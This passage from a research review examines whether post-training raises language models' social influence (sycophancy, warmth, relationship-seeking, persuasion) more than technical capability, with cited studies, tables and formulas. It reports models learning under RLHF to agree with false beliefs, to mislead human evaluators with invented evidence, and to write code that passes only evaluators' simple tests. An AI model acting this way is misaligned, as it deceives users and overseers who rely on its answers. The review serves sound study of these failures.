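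An invented example shows how adding a reward could change whether training favors correction or agreement. Suppose correction scores 0.4 higher than agreement on the main reward and 1 lower on the thumbs ratings, and only the weights on the two rewards change. If the thumbs ratings make up 10% of the total reward, correction keeps an advantage of 0.26. If they make up 40%, agreement has an advantage of 0.16. With β at 0.25, a model that started at 40% agreement would end up at 19% in the first case and 56% in the second.

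Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the good results from users.

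The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged. The episode supports the fourth premise, that benchmark scores do not reflect changes in social behavior. The evidence is OpenAI's own account, though, and the company did not publish scores or an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to delay a launch.

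### Approval without correctness

A rater who cannot check an answer has to judge how correct it looks. Training on approval may then teach a model to give answers that look right, even if the user has no opinion for it to agree with. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long passages and a set of programming problems.

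For the reading questions, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. They ran RLHF with either a reward model trained on human judgments of such arguments or a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they used another model of the same size and rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because their human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

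Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated answers to questions, with three minutes for each question, and 10 students who knew Python evaluated programs, with ten minutes for each. They didn't know which answers came from before RLHF and which came from after, and they earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how much more often they approved an answer after RLHF, how often their judgments were wrong, and how often they accepted a wrong answer.

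| Task and reward | Rise in approval (pp) | Wrong judgments | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. The evaluators did not seem to try less hard, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and no longer contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed harder ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong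 answers misled people far less often.

The training setup gave the reading model little chance to improve, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that RLHF raises influence but not technical capability. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models saw the question, the two answers and the argument but never the story, so they could not tell which answer was correct. The model in training saw only the beginning of each story. GPT-4o judged that this excerpt was not enough to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases.

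Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using the full story and a newer Llama model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, whereas it had declined when they repeated the original setup. The missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task, but it may not be the only reason for the original result. The programming experiment had a milder version of this flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

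Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so no one has shown whether the corrected model would mislead people. They accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' error rates still show how often people misjudged answers when a model could earn approval but had little chance of learning the right answer. Those conditions may be realistic for tasks that are too hard for both the model and its raters. But the error rates are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which a model can often earn approval by being correct.

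### Whether yielding to people influences them

A model can influence a user by agreeing with them. The user may hold the same opinion with more confidence, or act on it when they otherwise would not have, and both count as changes in what people believe or do. This is true even if the user's opinion also influenced the model's answer.

Standard persuasion experiments can miss such an effect because they measure movement towards one assigned position. If half the users start at 70 on an agreement scale and half at 30, a sycophantic assistant might move the first group to 75 and the second to 25. The average would stay at 50, so the measured persuasive effect would be zero even though everyone's views had become more extreme.

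*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* explains how agreement can raise confidence even in someone who reasons well. Suppose someone believes that a hidden rule allows only rising even numbers, when it allows any rising numbers. If an assistant offers 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24, both examples follow the real rule and seem to confirm the guess, but neither could have revealed the mistake. In the experiment, people's confidence rose by 5.4 points with an ordinary GPT model, and its examples made them less likely to discover the rule.

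Sycophancy can also affect how people treat others. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also had more trust in the model's competence and integrity than people who talked to a less sycophantic one. These results held across scenarios and kinds of participant. If users trust a model more when it agrees with them, their ratings will tend to reward agreement, and training on those ratings may make the next version even more agreeable.

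In another experiment, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an objective one and two that were sycophantic to different degrees, and found a clearer effect on trust than on confidence. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in the ordinary assistant at 4.26 and in the objective one at 3.73. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points, but the rise did not differ significantly between the four assistants. People became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the objective assistant and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one, but this difference fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

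The conflicting results on confidence may come from differences between the tasks. Examples that all fit a wrong guess mislead people in a specific way, while an everyday discussion gives them other reasons to feel surer of themselves. The choice of comparison also matters, because a sycophantic assistant may leave people no more confident than an ordinary one does and still not raise the doubts that an objective one would.

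These experiments compared assistant behaviors, so they do not measure how much a given amount of RLHF affects users. Connecting RLHF to effects on users also requires the evidence that training changes how often a model agrees.

### Training that reduces sycophancy

Post-training can also make a model less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement is

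c = β ln(M₁/M₀),

where M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) for agreeing replies and M₀ the average for correcting ones. If M₁ is smaller than M₀, no penalty is needed. In the invented example, c is 0.25 × 2, or 0.5. This cancels the advantage of agreement exactly, and the model goes on agreeing 40% of the time instead of rising to 83%. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the result of ordinary RLHF the least.

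The penalty only stops sycophancy from rising, so a developer who finds 40% too high needs a larger penalty. The method also requires a program that can detect when a reply endorses a false belief. This is hard when the model hints at agreement or leaves out an objection, and training may teach the model to exploit the program's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar penalty during best-of-k selection.

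Wei and colleagues changed the training examples instead. They turned labelled data from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as that a film review is positive. They added a simulated user who agreed or disagreed with each claim at random, so the user's opinion didn't help the model find the right answer. Each model trained only on claims it could already judge correctly without seeing the opinion, because otherwise it might have learned to guess.

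After 1,000 training steps, the instruction-tuned PaLM models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions with no correct answer. The effect was clearer on false sums. Before training, the models rejected almost all of these sums when the user gave no opinion but accepted them when the user agreed with them. Afterwards, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them in both cases. The smallest began to accept every false sum, perhaps because it could not distinguish true claims from false ones.

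The training took six hours on 512 chips for the largest model and 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest. This improvement has no compute-equivalent gain, because a larger PaLM model was more sycophantic, and more pretraining would have increased sycophancy.

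## Warmth and rapport: what fine-tuning changes and what it leaves alone

Supervised fine-tuning on friendlier replies can make a model more sycophantic, even when nobody rewards it for winning approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the *Nature* version of their 2025 preprint. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead people to infer good intentions. They tested each model before and after the training, so the study also shows whether a social trait can change while benchmark scores stay the same.

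### Teaching five models to sound warm

The training data came from 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users, which contained 3,667 replies. The researchers sampled evenly across factual, creative, technical and advice requests, refusals, and everything else. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply to add empathy, reassurance and an informal tone while keeping the facts unchanged. The researchers trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies.

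The researchers measured warmth with the GPT-2 ratio described earlier, using a wider range of speakers that included mentors and dictators. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after the second pass. Human raters also found the new replies warmer than the old ones.

The warm models made more mistakes on four sets of questions, about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 points on medicine, and averaged 7.4 points after adjustment for model and task. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points fits only some models and conditions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after warmth training, as reported in the preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general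 knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | The four question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 63.8 → 55.2 | 77.1 → 75.2 | 70.7 → 70.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 70.5 → 70.5 | 84.9 → 82.2 | 83.0 → 67.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 81.7 → 82.9 | 86.3 → 86.4 | 82.7 → 73.0 |
| Llama-70B | 83.4 → 83.3 | 89.3 → 88.9 | 78.5 → 73.7 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 → 82.2 | 85.9 → 86.7 | 91.9 → 87.8 |

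In one analysis, the warm models made 7.6 percentage points more errors than the originals when users stated no belief and 11.0 points more when users stated a wrong answer. The false belief therefore widened the gap by only 3.4 points, so the 11.0-point figure overstates the rise in sycophancy.

Adding a sad remark to the question widened the average gap from 7.4 to 11.9 percentage points, but the gap did not widen for every model. Qwen-32B's grew from 9.7 to 20.8 points, while GPT-4o's narrowed from 4.1 to 2.3 and Mistral-Small's from 15.1 to 9.2.

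### Comparing a model with itself

Two models with similar benchmark scores usually differ in pretraining data, size and post-training, and any of these could explain why one is warmer. Comparing a model with its own earlier version avoids this problem because only the added training differs.

It also avoids a difficulty in measuring divergence, ΔS − bΔG, where S is here the warmth score and G is general capability. Estimating the slope b requires data on many models. But in four of the five models, both benchmark scores changed by less than 3 points, so bΔG is small unless the slope is very steep, and nearly all of the rise in warmth counts as divergence. The exception is Llama-8B, whose knowledge score fell. If more capable models tend to be warmer, the trend would predict a drop in warmth for that model, so its divergence would be larger than its rise in warmth.

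However, the result depends on which tests are used to measure G. Trivia and medical questions also have checkable answers, so warmth training did reduce one kind of technical performance. The study supports the fourth premise, that benchmark scores don't reflect the change, for MMLU and GSM8K but not for every benchmark.

MMLU scores did not even reliably show which models had become less accurate. Mistral-Small lost 15 points on the four question sets and nothing on MMLU, while Llama-8B did the reverse. Part of Llama-8B's MMLU drop may be due to format, because a program searched each reply for the chosen option, and a chattier model may not state its choice in the expected way. Format cannot explain the whole pattern, since GSM8K also requires the model to write out its answer and those scores held up.

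The warm models may still have encoded the correct answers to many of the questions they got wrong. When asked for the deadliest war in which the United States took no part, the warm GPT-4o answered the Second World War, then added that the country had played a significant role in it.

### What the cold models rule out

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 percentage points below. So fine-tuning on these conversations was not enough to cause the loss of accuracy.

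The cold models also make bad training data an unlikely cause. GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If it had introduced factual errors while adding the warmth, the cold replies would probably have contained them too.

Two other explanations fit the data poorly. The warm models wrote shorter replies (an average of 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals), but adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 percentage points. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, which suggests that the training had not weakened their safety behaviour in general.

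It is less clear which part of warmth causes the harm. The cold replies were more direct and concise as well as less friendly, and GPT-4o was instructed to validate the user's feelings in the warm ones. A model might generalise from validating feelings to validating beliefs. If so, a friendly style without the validation might reduce accuracy less.

Accuracy does not always fall when a model is warm. The researchers also instructed some of the original models in writing to be warm, without further training. Llama-70B's accuracy on the unaltered questions rose from 78.1% to 82.5%, while Qwen-32B's fell from 82.6% to 78.5%.

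### Relationship-seeking by dose

Ibrahim and colleagues measured what warm models write. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how people are affected by a similar trait, which they call relationship-seeking. It includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user.

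They varied the trait with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a further list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running:

A′ = A + λv.

Here A stands for the original activations, v for the vector and λ for the dose. The researchers learned v from about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a distant one. They adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely relative to the distant one, and subtracting it did the opposite. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B at doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. In a calibration study with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with the dose, and the replies stayed coherent.

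Steering alters a model while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged, so it is not post-training. The experiment therefore shows that relationship-seeking can vary separately from technical capability, but not that developers' training has this effect. Steering changed scores little on most of the 12 benchmarks the researchers ran, where they stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's at the doses used in the trials.

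Sycophancy was a clear exception, rising from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than in the trials. The vector therefore changed agreement along with friendliness, and either could have caused the effects on people.

### More attachment, no better wellbeing

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a dose and a subject, either personal matters or British policy. The table compares people who had relationship-seeking models (positive doses) with those who had relationship-avoiding ones (negative doses). Differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

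| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Finding the model engaging | +7.4 |
| Liking it | +5.4 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

A dose of 0.5 had the strongest effect on engagement and attachment. People liked the models less at a dose of 1, perhaps because excessive claims of lived experience and displays of emotion are off-putting from a machine.

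The appeal of relationship-seeking models also faded, with their lead on engagement falling from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Feeling understood declined by 1.7 points a week across all doses, while sadness at the end of the week rose by 1.9. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between wanting and liking, which psychologists also see in addiction. But most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, so some of it may have been an ordinary reaction to losing access.

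Relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to wellbeing after a month. The difference in emotional health, a combined score for mood, anxiety and depression, was 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which covers loneliness and social connection, it was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). People's mood was 2.5 points more positive right after a conversation with a relationship-seeking model, but this benefit shrank over the month.

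These intervals rule out all but small differences between the effects of a warmer model and a colder one. They do not show whether talking to either model is better than not talking to an AI, because everyone in the trial used one. People in a separate study had only one session, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports on a three-week trial that did include a group without AI. Every other day, the other groups sought advice on personal situations from a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model. The harm named in the title is compatible with the null result for social health, because a person can have as many friends as before and feel no lonelier, yet find it more of an effort to talk to them.

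### Training on social goals

Warmth training teaches a model a manner of speaking, whatever the purpose of the conversation. A developer could instead reward a model for achieving goals through conversation. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) does this with reinforcement learning on SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which language models pursue goals in role-played social situations.

Success depends on a whole conversation, so a single reward at the end does little to show which remarks helped. *Sotopia-RL* instead assigns credit to individual remarks and combines several kinds of reward into one. According to the paper, both steps are essential and together achieve state-of-the-art performance on SOTOPIA.

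This is evidence that training can improve performance on simulated social tasks. Showing that social and technical capability diverge would also require scores on mathematics, knowledge and coding tests from before and after the training. Better results in role-play may partly reflect better planning or a better grasp of the instructions, either of which could raise technical scores too. The gains of the persuader trained on simulated listeners varied with the listener, which suggests that gains with simulated partners may not carry over to people.

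### Skill or style

The case for calling warmth a style is strong. Ibrahim and colleagues made models warmer by fine-tuning them on a few thousand replies, which had been rewritten without deliberately changing their content. Kirk and colleagues raised and lowered warmth with a single vector at one layer, and a written instruction can also make a model warmer. These results suggest that post-training mostly elicits a way of talking that the model learned in pretraining.

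In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people apparently took a friendly manner as a sign that the model knew them. Some models could draw on summaries of a person's earlier conversations, but this memory had mostly null effects. Relationship-seeking, by contrast, made even the models without memory seem 13.2 points more personalised.

Relationship-seeking is a style, but it counts as social influence because it changed how people felt about the model and whether they intended to seek AI companionship. Calling it a skill is generous, because the model did not have to judge what each person needed. Knowing when to be less warm would be better evidence of skill, since the highest dose of relationship-seeking put people off and the warm models often failed to correct mistakes.

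### Whether rapport adds to persuasion

A friendly model might persuade people better because they trust it. Prompts that told models to persuade through empathy and listening had weak results, which is evidence against this, but those prompts also changed what the models talked about.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people each discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a control chatbot. Only the chatbot instructed to shift judgments did so, and the effect was larger two weeks later. People nevertheless rated the two chatbots as equally likable.

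This shows that a model can become more influential without becoming more likable. It does not show that liking has no effect, because people liked the two chatbots equally. They also rated the two as equally convincing, although only one had changed their minds. Ratings may therefore be a poor guide to why people gave more in the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, where they rated the model's emotional appeal above the canvassers'.

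*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) measured how close people felt to conversational agents that expressed different personalities, and how much they donated. Each extra point of closeness was associated with a €1.00 larger donation, compared with €0.97 for trust and €0.92 for perceived competence. But generous people may rate everything about an agent more highly, and deciding to give may make people feel closer to it. A good overall impression of the agent explains the similar figures at least as well as a specific effect of rapport does.

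A better test would randomly vary rapport and then measure persuasion. Kirk and colleagues collected such data. In their policy conversations, the models argued for a position, and participants rated their support for it before and after the conversation. In weekly tasks, the model also discussed moral dilemmas with people or giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers left the results for a separate paper.

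Warmth could make a single conversation less persuasive. The warm models' replies were 16% shorter, and if they contained fewer factual claims, they would lose some of what seems to make models persuasive. Over months, however, rapport might increase a model's total influence by bringing people back more often, even if each conversation is no more persuasive. Relationship-seeking models raised people's intention to seek AI companionship, but nobody has shown that this leads to larger changes in their opinions.

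### The missing comparison with scale

Researchers have compared the effects of post-training and scale on persuasiveness. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, covers both persuasion and relationship-seeking, but its relationship-seeking result comes from comparing doses and amounts of exposure, not models of different scale.

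The studies of warmth don't provide the comparison either. The five models Ibrahim and colleagues trained vary widely in size, but they also come from different developers with different post-training. The researchers adjusted GPT-4o's learning rate so that its warmth would rise much as it had in the smaller models, so the similar warmth of large and small models after training is partly a result of the design. The loss of accuracy on the four question sets doesn't rise or fall steadily with size. The smallest model lost almost nothing, two mid-sized models lost the most, and Llama-70B and GPT-4o fell in between.

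Kirk and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on a 1-to-10 scale. Model scale and post-training both changed over those years, so the analysis, which used release date as its predictor, cannot separate their effects.

None of these studies measures the effects of warmth training and scale in the same units, so the second premise, that post-training adds more than scale, is untested for rapport. Calculating a compute-equivalent gain requires β, here the rise in warmth for each tenfold increase in compute. Researchers could estimate β by giving base models of several sizes from one family the same chat-tuning and asking people to rate their warmth. They could then train one of the models for warmth and compare its gain with β.

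The answer may depend on what people rate. If they rate friendliness of tone, β could be close to zero, because even small models can imitate it. Post-training would then easily add more than scale, but the compute-equivalent gain would be very large or undefined. If people rate how well a model understands their situation after a long conversation, larger models may have an advantage, and post-training would need a larger effect to add more than scale.

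## How much post-training raises technical capability

The argument's third premise is that post-training does not raise technical capability as much as it raises skill at social influence. Warmth training fits this premise because it barely changed most models' scores in mathematics and general knowledge. Two OpenAI papers from 2022 and 2023 seemed to support the premise for post-training in general. Developers have since used post-training to produce large technical gains, so the premise now holds only for some kinds of post-training.

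### Early evidence for the premise

After OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences, people preferred its output to that of an untuned model over a hundred times larger. But *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that this training lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including two reading-comprehension tests and French-to-English translation. The researchers called this loss an alignment tax. They greatly reduced it by mixing next-token prediction on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, and raters liked the resulting model just as much.

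The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public, benchmark-like language tasks. Raters preferred the resulting models' replies to those of a baseline model less than 30% of the time, compared with 73.4% for InstructGPT, which was trained on human approval.

InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 on some checkable measures. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. When it had to answer using only a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

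The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tests this more directly by comparing GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams changed much more. They rose by 11.6 percentage points on a chemistry olympiad exam and by 10 points on the quantitative part of the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, but fell by 6.8 points on the writing part of the SAT and by 5.2 points on its mathematics part. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, but the stable average could also hide real gains in some subjects and losses in others.

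Multiple-choice questions suit a base model because it only has to pick an option. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for free-response questions, where its method probably favoured models that can follow instructions. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, suggests how large that advantage can be. Human graders gave the base versions of Ministral 3 and DeepSeek-V3 2.5% and 2.7% of the available marks, and the post-trained versions scored far higher. The base models answered every question but rarely supplied the required analysis. A written test can therefore exaggerate how much skill post-training adds, while a multiple-choice test can miss an improvement in working through long problems.

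### Training on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards only what a program can verify, not what raters approve of. Amazon's Rufus-Air went through this training after supervised fine-tuning had already raised its scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) measures the effect of reinforcement learning more cleanly, because the Chinese company DeepSeek applied it directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to produce R1-Zero.

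At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program rewarded answers that were correct and that kept the reasoning separate from the final answer in a set format. The training algorithm then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / SD(r),

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the 16 answers to the same question. Suppose all 16 follow the format and 4 are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success on a hard question has the strongest effect. No one gave the model examples of good reasoning.

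The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Some older accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% as the final score. The base model stayed the same, so more pretraining cannot explain any of the gain. Learning the answer format may explain some of the early improvement, but probably not the continued rise.

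The model also learned to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. When the researchers doubled the maximum length late in training, answer length and the score both jumped. Part of the gain therefore comes from spending more computation on each question. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, also needed more computation per question. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), o1 scored 74.4% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, but it cost nearly six times as much and was 30 times slower.

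Much of R1-Zero's gain may come from eliciting skills the base model already had. The base model's pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek suggests that the base model could therefore already generate plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning identified and improved. R1-Zero's gain still counts against the third premise, because measured technical capability rose either way, and the gains in persuasiveness may also come from elicitation.

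Smaller models can gain from imitating these solutions. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* describes Qwen and Llama models that outperformed o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, on mathematics and coding tasks after training on R1's solutions. But training two Llama models to imitate successful persuasive conversations barely made them more persuasive, perhaps because a correct solution contains the steps that make it correct, while a conversation doesn't necessarily show why it persuaded someone.

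### Accuracy and approval in DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style.
2. Reinforcement learning, mainly on checkable answers.
3. More supervised fine-tuning, now including writing and other general tasks.
4. Reinforcement learning on both checkable answers and the scores of reward models for helpfulness and safety.

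The table shows scores before and after each round of reinforcement learning. GPQA tests science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use a language model in place of human judges to compare replies to open-ended prompts.

| Test | Stage 2 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| GPQA | 66.1 → 70.7 | 71.2 → 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5 → 63.5 | 64.6 → 65.9 |
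| AlpacaEval | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

Stage 2 raised the AIME score by 15 points but had mixed effects on the two preference tests. Stage 4 raised the preference scores by 25.5 and 16.7 points and the AIME score by only 1.7, so the gains depended largely on what DeepSeek rewarded.

The separation is not complete, since Stage 4 also raised the model's rating in programming contests from 1746 to 2029, perhaps because it still rewarded correct code. Part of the ArenaHard gain may come from training for the benchmark itself, because the helpfulness reward model learned from comparisons that DeepSeek-V3 made using ArenaHard's prompt format. The table is evidence that approval can rise without a matching rise in accuracy, but it does not measure influence on people.

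### The gain in index points and in compute

Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI, shows whether the gains extend beyond a few tests. GPT-4o scored 128.8 in May 2024 and o1 scored 142.7 in December. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. At that rate, the 14-point difference would equal nearly three doublings. But outsiders don't know whether GPT-4o and o1 share a base model, so post-training may not explain all of the difference.

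Pairs of open models built on the same base allow a better comparison. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.0 and R1 scores 139.7, a gain of 6.7 points. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scores 139.0 without extended reasoning and 145.0 with it, a gain of 6.0 points. However, other parts of the post-training may also have differed within each pair.

Meta's Llama 3.1 models give a rough idea of how much scale would produce the same gain. The 405-billion-parameter model took about 32 times the compute of the 8-billion-parameter model and scores 13.9 points higher, a gain of 9.3 points per order of magnitude of compute. Between the 70-billion and 405-billion models, the gain is only 5.2 points per order of magnitude. Using these two slopes as β in the formula 10^(Δ/β) gives reasoning post-training a compute-equivalent gain of between 4 and 19. The true uncertainty is larger, because each slope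 depends on two models whose scores have wide margins of error.

This range fits the estimate in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that reasoning techniques can let a model reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. Epoch calls its figure rough and notes that the effect varies by benchmark. For persuasiveness, the compute-equivalent gain from the reward model was about 18 for the chat-tuned Llama models and 2.5 for developer-tuned ones. Post-training aimed at technical capability can therefore produce gains similar in size to those from post-training aimed at persuasion, so the third premise is false as a general claim.

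Epoch also argues that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. It estimates that GPT-5 used about a sixth as much, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Before reasoning models, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, so they could expand post-training many times over without adding much to total compute. GPT-5 still scores 150.0 on the index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5, though better pretraining data or model design may also have contributed to its lead.

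According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The difference may partly reflect developers putting their best work into reasoning models. Epoch AI also dates a sharp acceleration in the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, so reasoning training may not be the only cause of the acceleration.

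### The two versions of GPT-4o

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. How much this widened the gap between social and technical capability depends on how much the model's technical capability also improved. The few available scores, some from weak sources, suggest that it improved substantially.

BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT’s latest model may be a regression in performance* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, measured the August version at 51% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. The comparison site LLMBase's *GPT-4o (March 2025, chatgpt-4o-latest) vs o1-mini* lists the March version at 65.5% on GPQA. If both figures refer to the same questions, the score rose by about 14 points. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o (March 2025, chatgpt-4o-latest)* classifies the March version as a non-reasoning model,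 so the gain didn't come from reasoning at length before each answer.

In between, OpenAI released the November 2024 version, which it promoted for its more natural and engaging writing. Artificial Analysis measured it at only 39% on GPQA Diamond, and Digital Trends reported that it ran more than twice as fast, which raised the question of whether it was a smaller model. But its score on Epoch's index was 129.3, almost the same as the August version's 129.1, so a large change on GPQA need not mean a large change in general capability.

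The March version might score about 136 on Epoch's index, 7 points more than the August version. This rough estimate is based on a comparison with o1-mini, which scores 136.6. On LLMBase, the March version is ahead of o1-mini on GPQA (65.5% to 60.3%) but slightly behind on a composite intelligence index (18.6 to 20.4).

The returns to scale give an estimate of how much persuasion a 7-point improvement on the index would predict. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 1.59 percentage points more persuasion and, in the Llama models, with 5.2 to 9.3 more index points. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a slope b of 0.17 to 0.30 percentage points of persuasion per index point. A 7-point improvement therefore predicts a persuasion gain of 1.2 to 2.1 points. The remaining 1.4 to 2.3 of the 3.5 points are divergence.

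To account for all of the best-known persuasion gain, the March version would need to have improved by at least 12 index points. That would put it at about 141, above DeepSeek-R1, but a score that high is unlikely for a model that trailed o1-mini overall. The gain was therefore probably part general improvement and part divergence. How much came from each is uncertain, because the slope combines persuasion and index data from different sets of models, and the persuasion gain has its own margin of error.

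The benchmarks and the persuasion experiment also may not have tested the same version of the model. OpenAI offered the March version under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest". Willison explains that this name refers to whatever model ChatGPT is using, which tends to change without warning. If the persuasion researchers used that name, they may have tested a slightly different version from the one with the published scores.

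### Reasoning training and social reasoning

Training on mathematics and code could also improve social skills if they too depend on careful reasoning. Most of the research on this concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. In a classic test, one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another character moves it. The model has to say where the first character will look for it.

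*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and found that the reasoning models generally did no better on theory-of-mind tests. However, the non-reasoning models improved when prompted to reason step by step, and the reasoning models improved when their reasoning was kept shorter. Some reasoning seems to help, but the long chains of reasoning that work for mathematics may not suit social questions.

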